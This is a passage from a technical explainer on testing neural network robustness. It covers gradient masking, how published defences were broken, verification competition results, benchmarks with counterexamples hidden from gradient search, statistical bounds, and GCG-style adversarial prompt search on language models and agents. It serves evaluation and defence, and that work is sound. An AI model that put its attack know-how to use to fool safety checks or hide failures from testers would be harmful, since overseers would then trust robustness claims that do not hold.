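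But this gradient only predicts how a changed instruction would affect the probability of the recorded actions. If the agent takes a different action early on, the rest of the record no longer applies. To find out what a candidate instruction does, the tester has to run the agent again from the start, including its tools. Doing this for 512 candidates would take between 1.3 × 10¹⁹ and 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a third to a half of the compute for the whole 500-step search on the short prompt, and would complete only one step. The tester can use less compute by searching for an input that changes a single decision within a recorded run, then rerunning the agent only on the few most promising results.

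## When the search misses failures that exist

A gradient search can use its whole computing budget and still miss counterexamples because the gradients may not point toward them. Researchers call this gradient masking. According to *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), a masked gradient may be too small, too noisy or pointed the wrong way, and developers can cause masking deliberately or by accident. A different search method may find the missed counterexamples easily.

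### Why gradients stop being useful

When a classifier's probabilities are saturated, a loss computed from the raw scores, such as AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio, restores the gradient. This doesn't help if the saturation is deeper in the network. For example, a sigmoid unit with an input of 20 multiplies any derivative passing back through it by about 2 × 10⁻⁹, whatever the loss is.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) generalised the workaround for quantised networks. On the backward pass, its method replaces rounding or another step-like function with any smooth function that resembles it.

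Suppose the two-input network from earlier sections, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), first rounds each input to the nearest tenth, and the search is for inputs where f ≥ 1.5. At (0.5, 0.5), a tiny change to either input doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is (0, 0) and the search can't move. If the backward pass ignores the rounding, the gradient is (2, −1). With signed steps of 0.2, the search then moves to (0.7, 0.3) and then (0.9, 0.1), where the network with rounding outputs 1.7.

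The smooth stand-in belongs only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the search became many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another.

Some networks switch off random units or resize the image by a random amount each time they run, so a gradient from one run is unreliable for the next. Testers can average the gradients from several runs, but this multiplies the computation needed for each step. Against one such defence, Athalye and colleagues found that ten runs per step were enough. Testers also have to decide what counts as a counterexample when the network's answer varies. In the strictest test by Athalye and colleagues, an image counted only if the network mislabelled it ten times out of ten.

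Other networks repeat a computation many times before they classify, for instance to clean up the image. The backward pass multiplies the derivatives of all the repetitions, which can make the gradient too small to guide the search. A hundred factors of 0.5, for example, multiply to about 10⁻³⁰. Computing the gradient through a stand-in for the whole loop often works. If the clean-up replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce, the search can also adjust the generator's input instead of the image, because the clean-up should leave the generator's own images unchanged.

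Training can mask gradients too, leaving no single component to replace. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) notes that many defences keep a network's gradients small during training. The loss may then be nearly flat around each training image but change sharply a little further out. Training can also produce gradients that point the wrong way. The tester can try more restarts, including some far from the original image, or check the result with a search that uses no gradients. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) mentions that researchers have used one such method, SPSA, to expose masked networks. SPSA estimates a direction by comparing the network's outputs at pairs of nearby points. The paper also describes a subtler problem that can arise when the loss is the difference between two scores. The gradient of one score can dominate and send the search in a poor direction.

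Robustness scores based on gradients have the same weakness. CLEVER samples gradients around an input to estimate the size of the smallest change that can alter the label. A 2018 paper on CLEVER shows, with a staircase function and other examples, that gradient masking can make this estimate too high, so the score is not a guaranteed minimum.

### The defences that broke in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all claimed to be robust against an attacker who knows the network's weights. They left out two defences that came with proofs. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The table shows six of those seven, with the share of images that the network still labelled correctly under attack.

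| Defence | Why the gradients failed | New attack | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Each pixel becomes a string of zeros and ones | Smooth stand-in | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Some steps are not differentiable, and some are random | Stand-in and averaging | Over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | The network drops random units | Averaging | – | 0% |
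| Random resizing and padding | The image changes at random | Averaging | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A long clean-up loop comes before the classifier | Stand-in | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | An image generator redraws the input | Stand-in | – | 55% |

The seventh method was a detector for adversarial images. Athalye and colleagues evaded it with images that the original classifier mislabelled with high confidence, without attacking the detector directly.

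Defense-GAN was the one defence they broke only partially. They found images that the generator could produce and the classifier mislabelled. A perfect clean-up step would have left these images unchanged, but the real one altered them, so this attack failed. A second attack, which used a stand-in for the clean-up step, succeeded 45% of the time.

The original evaluations had often stopped too early. The evaluation of activation pruning used only a single gradient step. The paper on random resizing tested a few fixed patterns and called a broader attack "computationally impossible", but averaging over random samples was enough for the attack to succeed.

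The developers' own results for thermometer encoding showed that their direct attack, which used the network's own gradients, was failing. When they combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, the direct attack left an accuracy of 80%. Images made to fool a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, though they should have been less effective than the direct attack. The new attack brought accuracy down to 30%, well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone.

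Athalye and colleagues could not weaken the claims for the remaining two defences, both forms of adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, who had already run all the checks for gradient masking that Athalye's team recommends.

These experiments show that standard attacks can fail completely on networks with many counterexamples. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the networks tested had defences designed to stop gradient attacks, and most large networks do not. The ImageNet experiments also used Inception v3, which has only about 24 million parameters.

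### What a simple search missed in 2026

The 2026 verification competition gives a broader measurement because many tools ran on the same problems. In the regular track, SuperSimple, the PGD-based baseline, found 1,007 violations, while the best tool, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182. The table breaks down these totals using results from Ladner and colleagues.

| Problems | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
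| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 662 | 662 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 127 | 126 |
| SAT ReLU (logic puzzles) | 50 | 34 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 47 | 38 |
| SoundnessBench | 45 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 38 | 35 |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | 6 | 0 |
| Seven other sets, with equal counts | 112 | 112 |
| Six sets with no listed result for SuperSimple | 95 | – |

SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN overall, but most of them were in safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters each. Excluding safeNLP, SuperSimple found 345 violations, 66% as many as the 520 that α,β-CROWN found.

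The six sets where SuperSimple has no listed result account for 95 of the 175 violations in the gap. Ladner and colleagues omit a tool from a set's results if it timed out on every problem, so these 95 misses may have more to do with hardware or software than with gradients. SuperSimple ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, while α,β-CROWN had a GPU.

Of the remaining 80 violations, 51 come from SoundnessBench and ml4acopf. SoundnessBench deliberately hides counterexamples from PGD, and the ml4acopf problems were adjusted until a simple PGD attack no longer succeeded. The misses on these benchmarks are real, but they don't show how often PGD fails on problems that weren't built or adjusted to resist it.

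SuperSimple missed another 16 counterexamples in the SAT ReLU set. These networks encode 3-SAT puzzles, whose inputs must be exactly 0 or 1, so the counterexamples are isolated points. On 14 of the 16 puzzles, SuperSimple gave a wrong answer rather than no answer, either a false proof or an invalid counterexample. SobolBox, which uses no gradients on the network and has a special mode for binary inputs, found 49 of the 50 counterexamples. It also found more violations than SuperSimple on ACAS Xu, 42 to 38.

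Even the best tool's total is only a minimum. On TinyImageNet, for instance, a verifier called Vibecheck found 39 violations, one more than α,β-CROWN.

### Counterexamples hidden from PGD

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) contains hidden counterexamples to catch faulty verifiers, whose false proofs can otherwise go unnoticed. In the 2023 competition, for example, no tool found a violation in a set of problems on image transformers. Marabou reported proofs for every problem in the set, and its claims later turned out to be unsound.

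To hide a counterexample, Zhou and colleagues choose a point in the allowed ball and train the network to give the wrong label there and the right label at the points PGD reaches. They keep the margin of the wrong label small, because a large one makes the point easier to find. The training runs PGD with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps, and keeps the 300 most recent results for each example so that the network continues to label them correctly.

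Zhou and colleagues then attacked the finished networks with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. On one network with 25 inputs and a ball of radius 0.5, the nearest correctly labelled point was on average 0.00026 away from the counterexample. A cube that extends this far in every direction fills about 10⁻⁸² of the ball. A gradient search can find such a small region from outside if the loss slopes towards it, but the training removes most of those slopes.

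The benchmark exposed bugs. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported false properties as proven because they shared a software library that handled one kind of pooling layer incorrectly. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a competition version in which every property was false, so any claimed proof suggested a bug. The 2026 version has 60 problems, and five tools proved the same 14. On the other 46, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39, n2v 14, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7.

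SuperSimple found none of the planted counterexamples, as the designers intended. A tester who relied on it would have had no sign that anything was wrong. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, so it knew how the counterexamples had been planted. That can't explain Vibecheck's result, because a different team built Vibecheck. Some searches can therefore find counterexamples that are hidden from PGD.

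### Binarised traffic-sign networks

Masking can also result from an ordinary design choice. A binarised network saves memory and energy by using a sign function to restrict its weights, its internal values or both to +1 and −1. This function is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* cites experiments by Galloway and colleagues in which gradient masking was greater in binarised networks than in ordinary ones, so some of the binarised networks' robustness was only apparent.

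The 2026 competition included three binarised networks that recognise traffic signs, with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. Each network had three images and five perturbation sizes, making 45 problems in total. α,β-CROWN found 36 violations, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. No tool proved that any of the 45 properties held.

All three tools ran on the same type of machine, so hardware doesn't explain the difference. If PyRAT had been the only tool, the networks might have seemed almost free of violations, although at least 80% of the properties were false. The results don't show that masking caused the difference, because the tools also differ in how they search and which layers they handle well.

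None of these results gives a miss rate for very large networks. Where SuperSimple has a listed result and found fewer violations than α,β-CROWN, the largest network had 3.6 million parameters. No tool found a violation in VGG-16, the only network in these results with more than 100 million parameters. But the causes of masking don't depend on size. A network with 100 billion parameters can also round its values or saturate its outputs, and a tester can usually run fewer restarts on it.

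### Signs of a failed search

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient search isn't working:

- A single gradient step succeeds more often than many steps.
- Attacks that don't use the network's gradients succeed more often than attacks that do.
- Some inputs survive even when the search may change them without limit.
- Random sampling finds counterexamples where the gradient search finds none.
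- Allowing larger changes doesn't increase the success rate.

According to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), success should also rise with the number of steps. For a large model, a tester can run most of these checks on a small sample of inputs, because they test the search rather than the model.

Repeating the search with larger perturbations can show that it misses failures. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so if the success rate is lower in the larger ball, the search has missed failures there. With a radius of 0.5, the search could turn every photograph into the same plain grey image, which can have only one label, so it should succeed on nearly every photograph with a different label. On VGG-16, 100 steps on each of 20 photographs would take about a second at 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second.

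For a language model, the tester can let the search change more tokens, such as 40 instead of 20. If the changeable tokens are the last ones in a 1,000-token input to the 70-billion-parameter model, using GCG to compare the two settings on five prompts would take about ten chip-hours.

**Random search.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points in the ball. Each point needs only a forward pass, so this takes about half a minute per photograph on VGG-16. For the language model, testing 100,000 random versions of the last 40 tokens would take about 25 minutes on one chip. If random search finds a counterexample that the gradient search missed, the gradient search needs repair. The tester learns little if random search finds nothing, because random points would almost never land in a pocket like those in SoundnessBench.

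Reusing counterexamples from another model takes even less computing, since each needs only one forward pass. This check revealed that the gradient search had missed failures in models using thermometer encoding.

If the success rate is still rising at the last restart, more restarts would probably find more counterexamples. A tester limited to 1,000 runs can learn more about the effect of restarts from ten runs on each of 100 inputs than from one run on each of 1,000. The ten runs also show what fewer would have found. If only one of the ten runs on an input finds a counterexample, a random five of them would include that run half the time. If many inputs have only one successful run out of ten, other inputs with none probably have counterexamples too.

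A success rate that stays at zero is harder to interpret. The property may hold, or every restart may have the same useless gradient. To tell these apart, the tester can nudge the input in a few random directions and compare the change in the loss with what the gradient predicts. This requires one backward pass and a few forward passes, which take a few seconds for the language model if it fits in memory. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes scores for it, so that testers don't have to design a special attack for every suspicious network.

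A search can pass all these checks and still be unreliable. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes two image classifiers with added noise that showed none of the five signs. The noise seemed to make them more robust against FGSM and a ten-step PGD attack. But when the researchers averaged the gradients over the noise, the networks were less robust than the same networks without it. A tester should therefore average the gradients whenever a model behaves randomly, even if it shows none of the five signs.

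The most direct test is to plant a failure, as the Trojan Detection Challenge did, and see whether the search finds it. Zimmermann and colleagues used planted counterexamples in 2022 to identify weak attacks, according to Zhou and colleagues. Planting a failure in a very large model requires some extra training, and finding it shows only that the search can find similar failures.

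## Statistical guarantees from sampling

When a gradient search finds no failures, the tester still doesn't know how often the network fails. Random sampling can put an upper limit on that rate, even for a closed model.

### The 3/n rule

If a network fails on a randomly drawn input with probability p, the chance that n independent draws all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n draws can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

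In the two-input example from earlier sections, the counterexamples fill 1/1,200 of the square. A thousand random points miss all of them 43% of the time. With 3,600 points the chance of missing them is 5%, as the rule predicts.

The rule is the same for any number of parameters or inputs, though each run of a larger network requires more computation. For a language model with 70 billion parameters, one forward pass on each of 100,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens takes about ten hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, less than half the time of a 500-step GCG search. If no prompt causes a failure, the failure rate is below 0.003%.

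This limit applies only to prompts drawn the same way. Even for those prompts, a rate of 0.003% would mean 30,000 failures in a billion requests. Sampling also gives almost no information about the worst input, which may lie in a tiny region like those in SoundnessBench.

### Randomised smoothing

Random samples can support a worst-case guarantee if the tester changes the classifier. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a "smoothed" classifier g from any classifier f. To label an image, g adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise is independent for each pixel and has standard deviation σ.

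The guarantee uses L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If f gives the top label to noisy copies of an image with probability at least p, and p is more than one half, then g gives the same label to every image within the radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for p = 0.84 and about 2 for p = 0.977.

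When an attacker moves the image, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap, so f's outputs can't all change at once. Cohen and colleagues prove that, among all f with the same p, the top label's probability falls most when f has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. If p is 0.977, this boundary lies 2σ from the image. Moving the image σ towards it lowers the probability of the top label to 0.84, and moving it 2σ lowers the probability to one half, where g's label can change.

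This argument assumes nothing about f's architecture. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so their procedure estimates it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and guess the top label.
2. Run f on 100,000 new copies and count how often it gives that label.
3. Calculate a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
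4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If all n copies get the same label, the lower limit is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. With α = 0.05, this is the 3/n rule again. With α = 0.001, it gives:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
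| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.3σ |

Ten times as many samples add only about half a σ at the bottom of the table. Adding more noise increases the radius directly, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on 500 ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-50 that they had trained on noisy images:

| L2 radius | Best σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
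|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 12% |

Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that g labels correctly with a certified radius at least this large. (For a radius of 2.0 they report 19% with σ = 0.5. That σ is probably a misprint, since 100,000 samples can't certify more than 1.9 at that noise level.)

Each photograph took 110 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. Both the card and the accuracies date from 2019, and ResNet-50 has only about 25 million parameters, so these results are a poor guide to what larger, current classifiers achieve. The amount of computation is easier to predict, because almost all of it is 100,000 forward passes. For VGG-16, these passes take about half a minute at 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second.

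The certified radii are small compared with the L-infinity balls in most gradient tests. Changing all 150,528 values of a photograph by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of about 12. A certified radius of 3.0 covers every change of up to about 2/255 per value, and for a radius of 0.5 the limit is only about a third of one brightness level (1/255).

The guarantee also applies only to g. The original network f may still mislabel an image very close to the one the tester certified. A developer who wants the protection has to deploy g, which runs f many times for every prediction. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%, but the program abstained on 12% of photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker may be able to force more abstentions by altering an image so that two labels are nearly tied.

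### CLEVER

Unlike random testing and smoothing, CLEVER, the robustness score that gradient masking can inflate, uses gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) bases this score on a guarantee. Suppose the network's top label leads another label by 2 points, and this lead can't shrink by more than 4 points per unit of distance. Then no change smaller than 2/4 = 0.5 can make the other label win. The number 4 is the largest gradient of the lead anywhere in the ball around the input.

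Finding that maximum exactly is impractical for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it from samples. It draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points, computes the gradient at each point, and records the size of the largest gradient in each batch. It then fits a curve from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to these 500 values and uses the curve's upper endpoint as the estimate. For VGG-16, computing the 512,000 gradients would take about five minutes for each pair of image and competing label at 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second.

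The samples can miss the steepest places, which makes the network look more robust than it is. The fitted curve is meant to correct for this. Weng and colleagues found that it matched the sampled maxima well for nearly all images, but a good match doesn't prove that nothing steeper lies between the samples.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". A security guarantee needs a lower limit on the smallest harmful change to the input, and CLEVER only estimates one.

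In the paper's staircase example, very thin, steep ramps join the steps, and the gradient is zero everywhere else. If each ramp takes up one ten-billionth of a step, the chance that any of 512,000 random versions of a 784-pixel image has a pixel on a ramp is only about 4%. CLEVER would therefore usually report high robustness, without any warning.

CLEVER's developers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that the score uses the network's raw outputs, which avoids saturation in the final layer, and samples many points, which helps it reach points outside small masked regions. They accepted that layers such as the staircase remained a concern.

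Weng and colleagues' own results show that the problem also occurs outside artificial examples. For 15% to 25% of images on Inception-v3, depending on the target label, the L2 CLEVER score was larger than a harmful change that an attack had already found, which a true lower limit would never be. They note that the excess was fairly small, and on two other ImageNet networks the score was too large for at most 4% of images. CLEVER therefore can't certify that a network is safe, but it can help a tester notice that an attack may be weak if the attack needs much larger changes than the score suggests.

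### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Under the 3/n rule, it takes about three billion tests without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in a billion. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000 using only about 65,000 model runs.

Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers. Judging by layer width and vocabulary size, each has roughly 50 to 60 million parameters, mostly in its vocabulary tables. The inputs were random sequences of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code or Spanish words, and were 21 to 34 tokens long. The task was to estimate how often a particular rare token would be the model's most probable next token. To find the correct answers, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind.

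Their most accurate methods use importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution where the rare output is more common, then corrects for the difference. Suppose one input in a million causes a failure, and the new distribution makes each of those inputs 10,000 times as likely. About 655 of 65,536 samples then fail. Counting each failure as 1/10,000 and dividing the total by the number of samples gives the original rate of about one in a million.

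Wu and Hilton used gradients in two ways to help find a suitable distribution. ITGIS treats every position in the text separately. It uses the average gradient to estimate how much each token raises the target's score, and makes helpful tokens more likely. MHIS adapts GCG into a random walk. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit high-scoring inputs more often. Unlike ITGIS, it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

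The paper also tests QLD, a method that doesn't search for inputs that cause the output. QLD splits the model's final internal values into two parts and recombines the parts from different samples, so 65,536 runs yield 4.3 billion artificial samples. The method works only to the extent that the two parts are statistically independent.

The table converts the average squared errors into typical factors by which an estimate was too high or too low.

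| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

ITGIS got worse as the models grew, probably because adding up the effects of separate tokens describes larger models less well. The errors also look smaller than a tester would see in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't know.

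*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) criticises this adjustment and compares the methods on the same models without it. For the rarest tokens, the two gradient-guided methods often found no input that produced the target and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Such a zero is weaker evidence than a zero from ordinary sampling, because the 3/n rule then bounds the failure rate only under the new distribution, which may make the undiscovered failures much less likely than they were under the original one.

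One method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, it might split an event with a probability of one in a billion into nine stages, each passed by one in ten of the samples that reach it. At each stage, the method keeps the samples that pass, copies them and varies the copies before moving to the next stage. It varies the model's internal values rather than its text, and draws those values from a simplified distribution fitted to real ones.

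The new method was more accurate than QLD when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, except for a near tie on the two-layer model under one measure. QLD did better when underestimates counted more, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone checking for catastrophic failures may prefer QLD for that reason, although this tendency was only observed in these models and is not guaranteed.

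Randomness can also come from the way the model samples its words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) fixes the prompt and estimates how often the model would give a harmful answer if asked repeatedly. The method alters the model's internal values to make an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and reweights them. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would include a harmful answer only about 5% of the time.

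*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates how often a model produces text above a chosen toxicity threshold when it continues an innocent story opening. It reuses the same samples to estimate the probabilities for lower thresholds.

These methods can reveal a rate that ordinary sampling would miss, but Wu and Hilton could measure the methods' errors only because they had found the correct rates by running tiny models billions of times. The same check on a model with 70 billion parameters would take tens of thousands of times as much compute as the 100,000 runs above.

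### Conformal methods

Some networks return too many numbers for a tester to certify each one separately. A segmentation network, for example, assigns each pixel of an image a label such as "road" or "pedestrian". If each of 262,144 pixels has its own guarantee with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, adding up these chances gives no useful guarantee for the whole image.

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, use conformal inference, a statistical method that uses a sample of past errors to set a limit on future ones. They run the network on random perturbed versions of an image, compress about 4,000 of the outputs to fewer dimensions, and build a simple shape that contains them all. They then run the network on 8,000 new perturbed images, measure each output's distance from the nearest point in the shape, and use those distances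 to decide how much to enlarge the shape.

The second-largest of the 8,000 errors sets the size of the enlargement. It would fail to cover 99.9% of future errors only if at most one of the 8,000 samples fell among the worst 0.1%. On average, eight samples would fall there, and the chance of at most one is 0.3%. This gives 99.7% confidence that at least 99.9% of perturbed images drawn in the same way produce outputs inside the enlarged shape.

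A pixel counts as robust if its original label scores higher than every other label throughout the shape. Hashemi and colleagues define a robust pixel as one whose label stays the same under every allowed perturbation, but the guarantee is weaker because the label may still change in up to 0.1% of the perturbed images. A gradient attack could find one of these images.

The limits are valid whatever the shape, so the method can use a rough shape for a complicated network. A poor fit to the outputs makes the limits less useful, because the errors are larger and the method marks more pixels as "unknown". *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, an earlier paper from the same group, trained a small ReLU network to imitate the large one and used the verifier NNV to bound the small network's outputs. NNV ran out of time or memory when many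 pixels could change.

| Network | Parameters | Samples for the limit | Share of perturbed images covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet, blood vessels in the eye | 5.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 minutes |
| BiSeNet, street scenes | 12.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 minutes |
| UNet, lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 minutes |
| HRNetV2, street scenes | 65.9 million | 921 | 99% | 3.5 minutes |

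All four networks have fewer than 100 million parameters, and the largest was tested with a simpler version of the method that gives a weaker guarantee. But the running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run and how many samples the tester wants, so nothing in the method rules out larger networks.

NNV and n2v, both from Vanderbilt University like most of Hashemi's team, came fifth and eighth in VNN-COMP 2026. A conformal guarantee wouldn't justify answering in that competition that a property holds. According to Ladner and colleagues, a single valid counterexample, however rare, makes that answer incorrect, and an incorrect answer loses 150 points.

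## Proving properties at the same scale with bound propagation

Bound propagation can rule out the rare failures that sampling misses, because the limits it computes on the network's values hold for every allowed input. If the limits on the output satisfy the property, no counterexample exists. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) presents this kind of method as a way to avoid the heavy computation of solver encodings.

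### From intervals to straight lines

The simplest limits are intervals. To find the highest possible value of a weighted sum, the program takes the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. For the lowest value it does the reverse. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

In the two-input network from earlier sections, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), both inputs lie between 0 and 1. This gives:

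- 2x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 2.
- x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1.
- f lies between 0 and 3.

The true maximum is 2, at (1, 0). The interval is too wide because it doesn't include the information that both ReLUs depend on the same inputs. The first reaches 2 only at (1, 0), and the second reaches 1 only at (0, 1). *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) states that this error grows quickly with depth.

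Albarghouthi describes theorems showing that suitable networks with precise interval bounds exist, so intervals could in principle be enough. But constructing such a network probably takes exponential time, so the theorems don't help verify an existing large network.

Straight lines give tighter limits, because they keep track of the inputs. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) is never above the line that joins its values at the two ends:

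ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

For the two ReLUs in the example, this gives:

ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) ≤ ⅔(2x₁ − x₂ + 1)

ReLU(x₂ − x₁) ≤ ½(x₂ − x₁ + 1)

Adding the two lines, the inputs partly cancel:

f ≤ (5/6)x₁ − (1/6)x₂ + 7/6

The right-hand side is largest at (1, 0), where it equals 2. The lines therefore prove f ≤ 2, which is the true maximum.

In a deeper network, a method called CROWN starts from the output and substitutes such lines layer by layer until only the inputs are left. Like backpropagation, it multiplies by the network's weights from the last layer to the first, but at each ReLU it multiplies by the slope of a line instead of by 1 or 0. CROWN takes more computation than a gradient because the lines depend on l and u for every ReLU, and finding tight values for these requires further backward passes that start from the inner layers.

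PyRAT, one of the leading verifiers, instead uses zonotopes, which represent each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. With x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, the two weighted sums become 0.5 + e₁ − 0.5e₂ and −0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, which preserves the fact that they share their inputs. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that weighted sums are exact in this form. Error enters only at ReLUs that might be on or off.

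### Tightening the bounds with gradients

A ReLU has one best linear upper bound but many possible lower bounds, because ReLU(z) ≥ αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. The best slope depends on the rest of the network, and α-CROWN finds it by gradient ascent.

Suppose the developer of the two-input network wants to prove that f is never less than x₁. This is true, but intervals can't show it. They give only f ≥ 0 and x₁ ≤ 1, so f − x₁ could be as low as −1. With slopes α₁ and α₂ for the two ReLUs, the lower lines give:

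f − x₁ ≥ (2α₁ − α₂ − 1)x₁ + (α₂ − α₁)x₂

If α₁ = 1, the right-hand side simplifies to (1 − α₂)(x₁ − x₂), whose lowest value is α₂ − 1, at (0, 1). Gradient ascent starts at α₂ = 0, where the guaranteed lower bound is −1, no better than before. The bound's derivative with respect to α₂ is 1, so gradient ascent raises α₂. With steps of 0.25, the bound rises to −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and then 0, which proves the property.

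A misleading gradient does much less harm here than in a search for counterexamples. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so if the ascent stalls, the bound is looser than it could be but still guaranteed to hold.

### Branch and bound

Even the best lines may leave a property undecided. Suppose the developer wants f to stay below 1.1 whenever x₁ ≤ 0.5. The two weighted sums now range from −1 to 1 and from −0.5 to 1, and the upper lines add up to:

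f ≤ (1/3)x₁ + (1/6)x₂ + 5/6

At (0.5, 1) this is about 1.17, which is too high, although f itself is only 0.5 there. Branch and bound divides the problem into cases and computes new limits for each. Here it's enough to split the second ReLU:

- If the unit is on, it equals x₂ − x₁ exactly, and f ≤ ½(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + x₂ − x₁ = ½x₂ + ½ ≤ 1.
- If the unit is off, it equals 0, and f ≤ ½(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) = x₁ − ½x₂ + ½ ≤ 1.

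Both cases satisfy the property, so it holds. If either case had stayed undecided, the program would have split again. With n undecided ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases, as with a solver, but the program splits only when the limits are too loose. For networks with few inputs, some tools split the input ranges instead.

α,β-CROWN, which has won most of the verification competitions, adds each case's condition to the bound with an adjustable multiplier, β. It tunes β by gradient as well, so it doesn't have to solve a linear program for every case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that this lets a GPU compute limits for thousands of cases together, as large matrix multiplications.

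### Why tools search before they prove

No bound, however tight, can prove a false property. A tool that started with branch and bound might split the problem many times before it found a counterexample that PGD would have found in a second, so SuperSimple runs PGD first. NNV also tries a fixed number of simulated inputs before it computes any bounds.

The competition running times listed by Ladner and colleagues show how much time is saved when a counterexample is easy to find. On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN usually reported violations in little more than a second, while most of its proofs took between 20 and 60 seconds. On SoundnessBench, whose counterexamples are hidden from PGD, the proofs took less than a second, but the counterexamples took from 20 seconds to almost two minutes.

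### A rule for every operation

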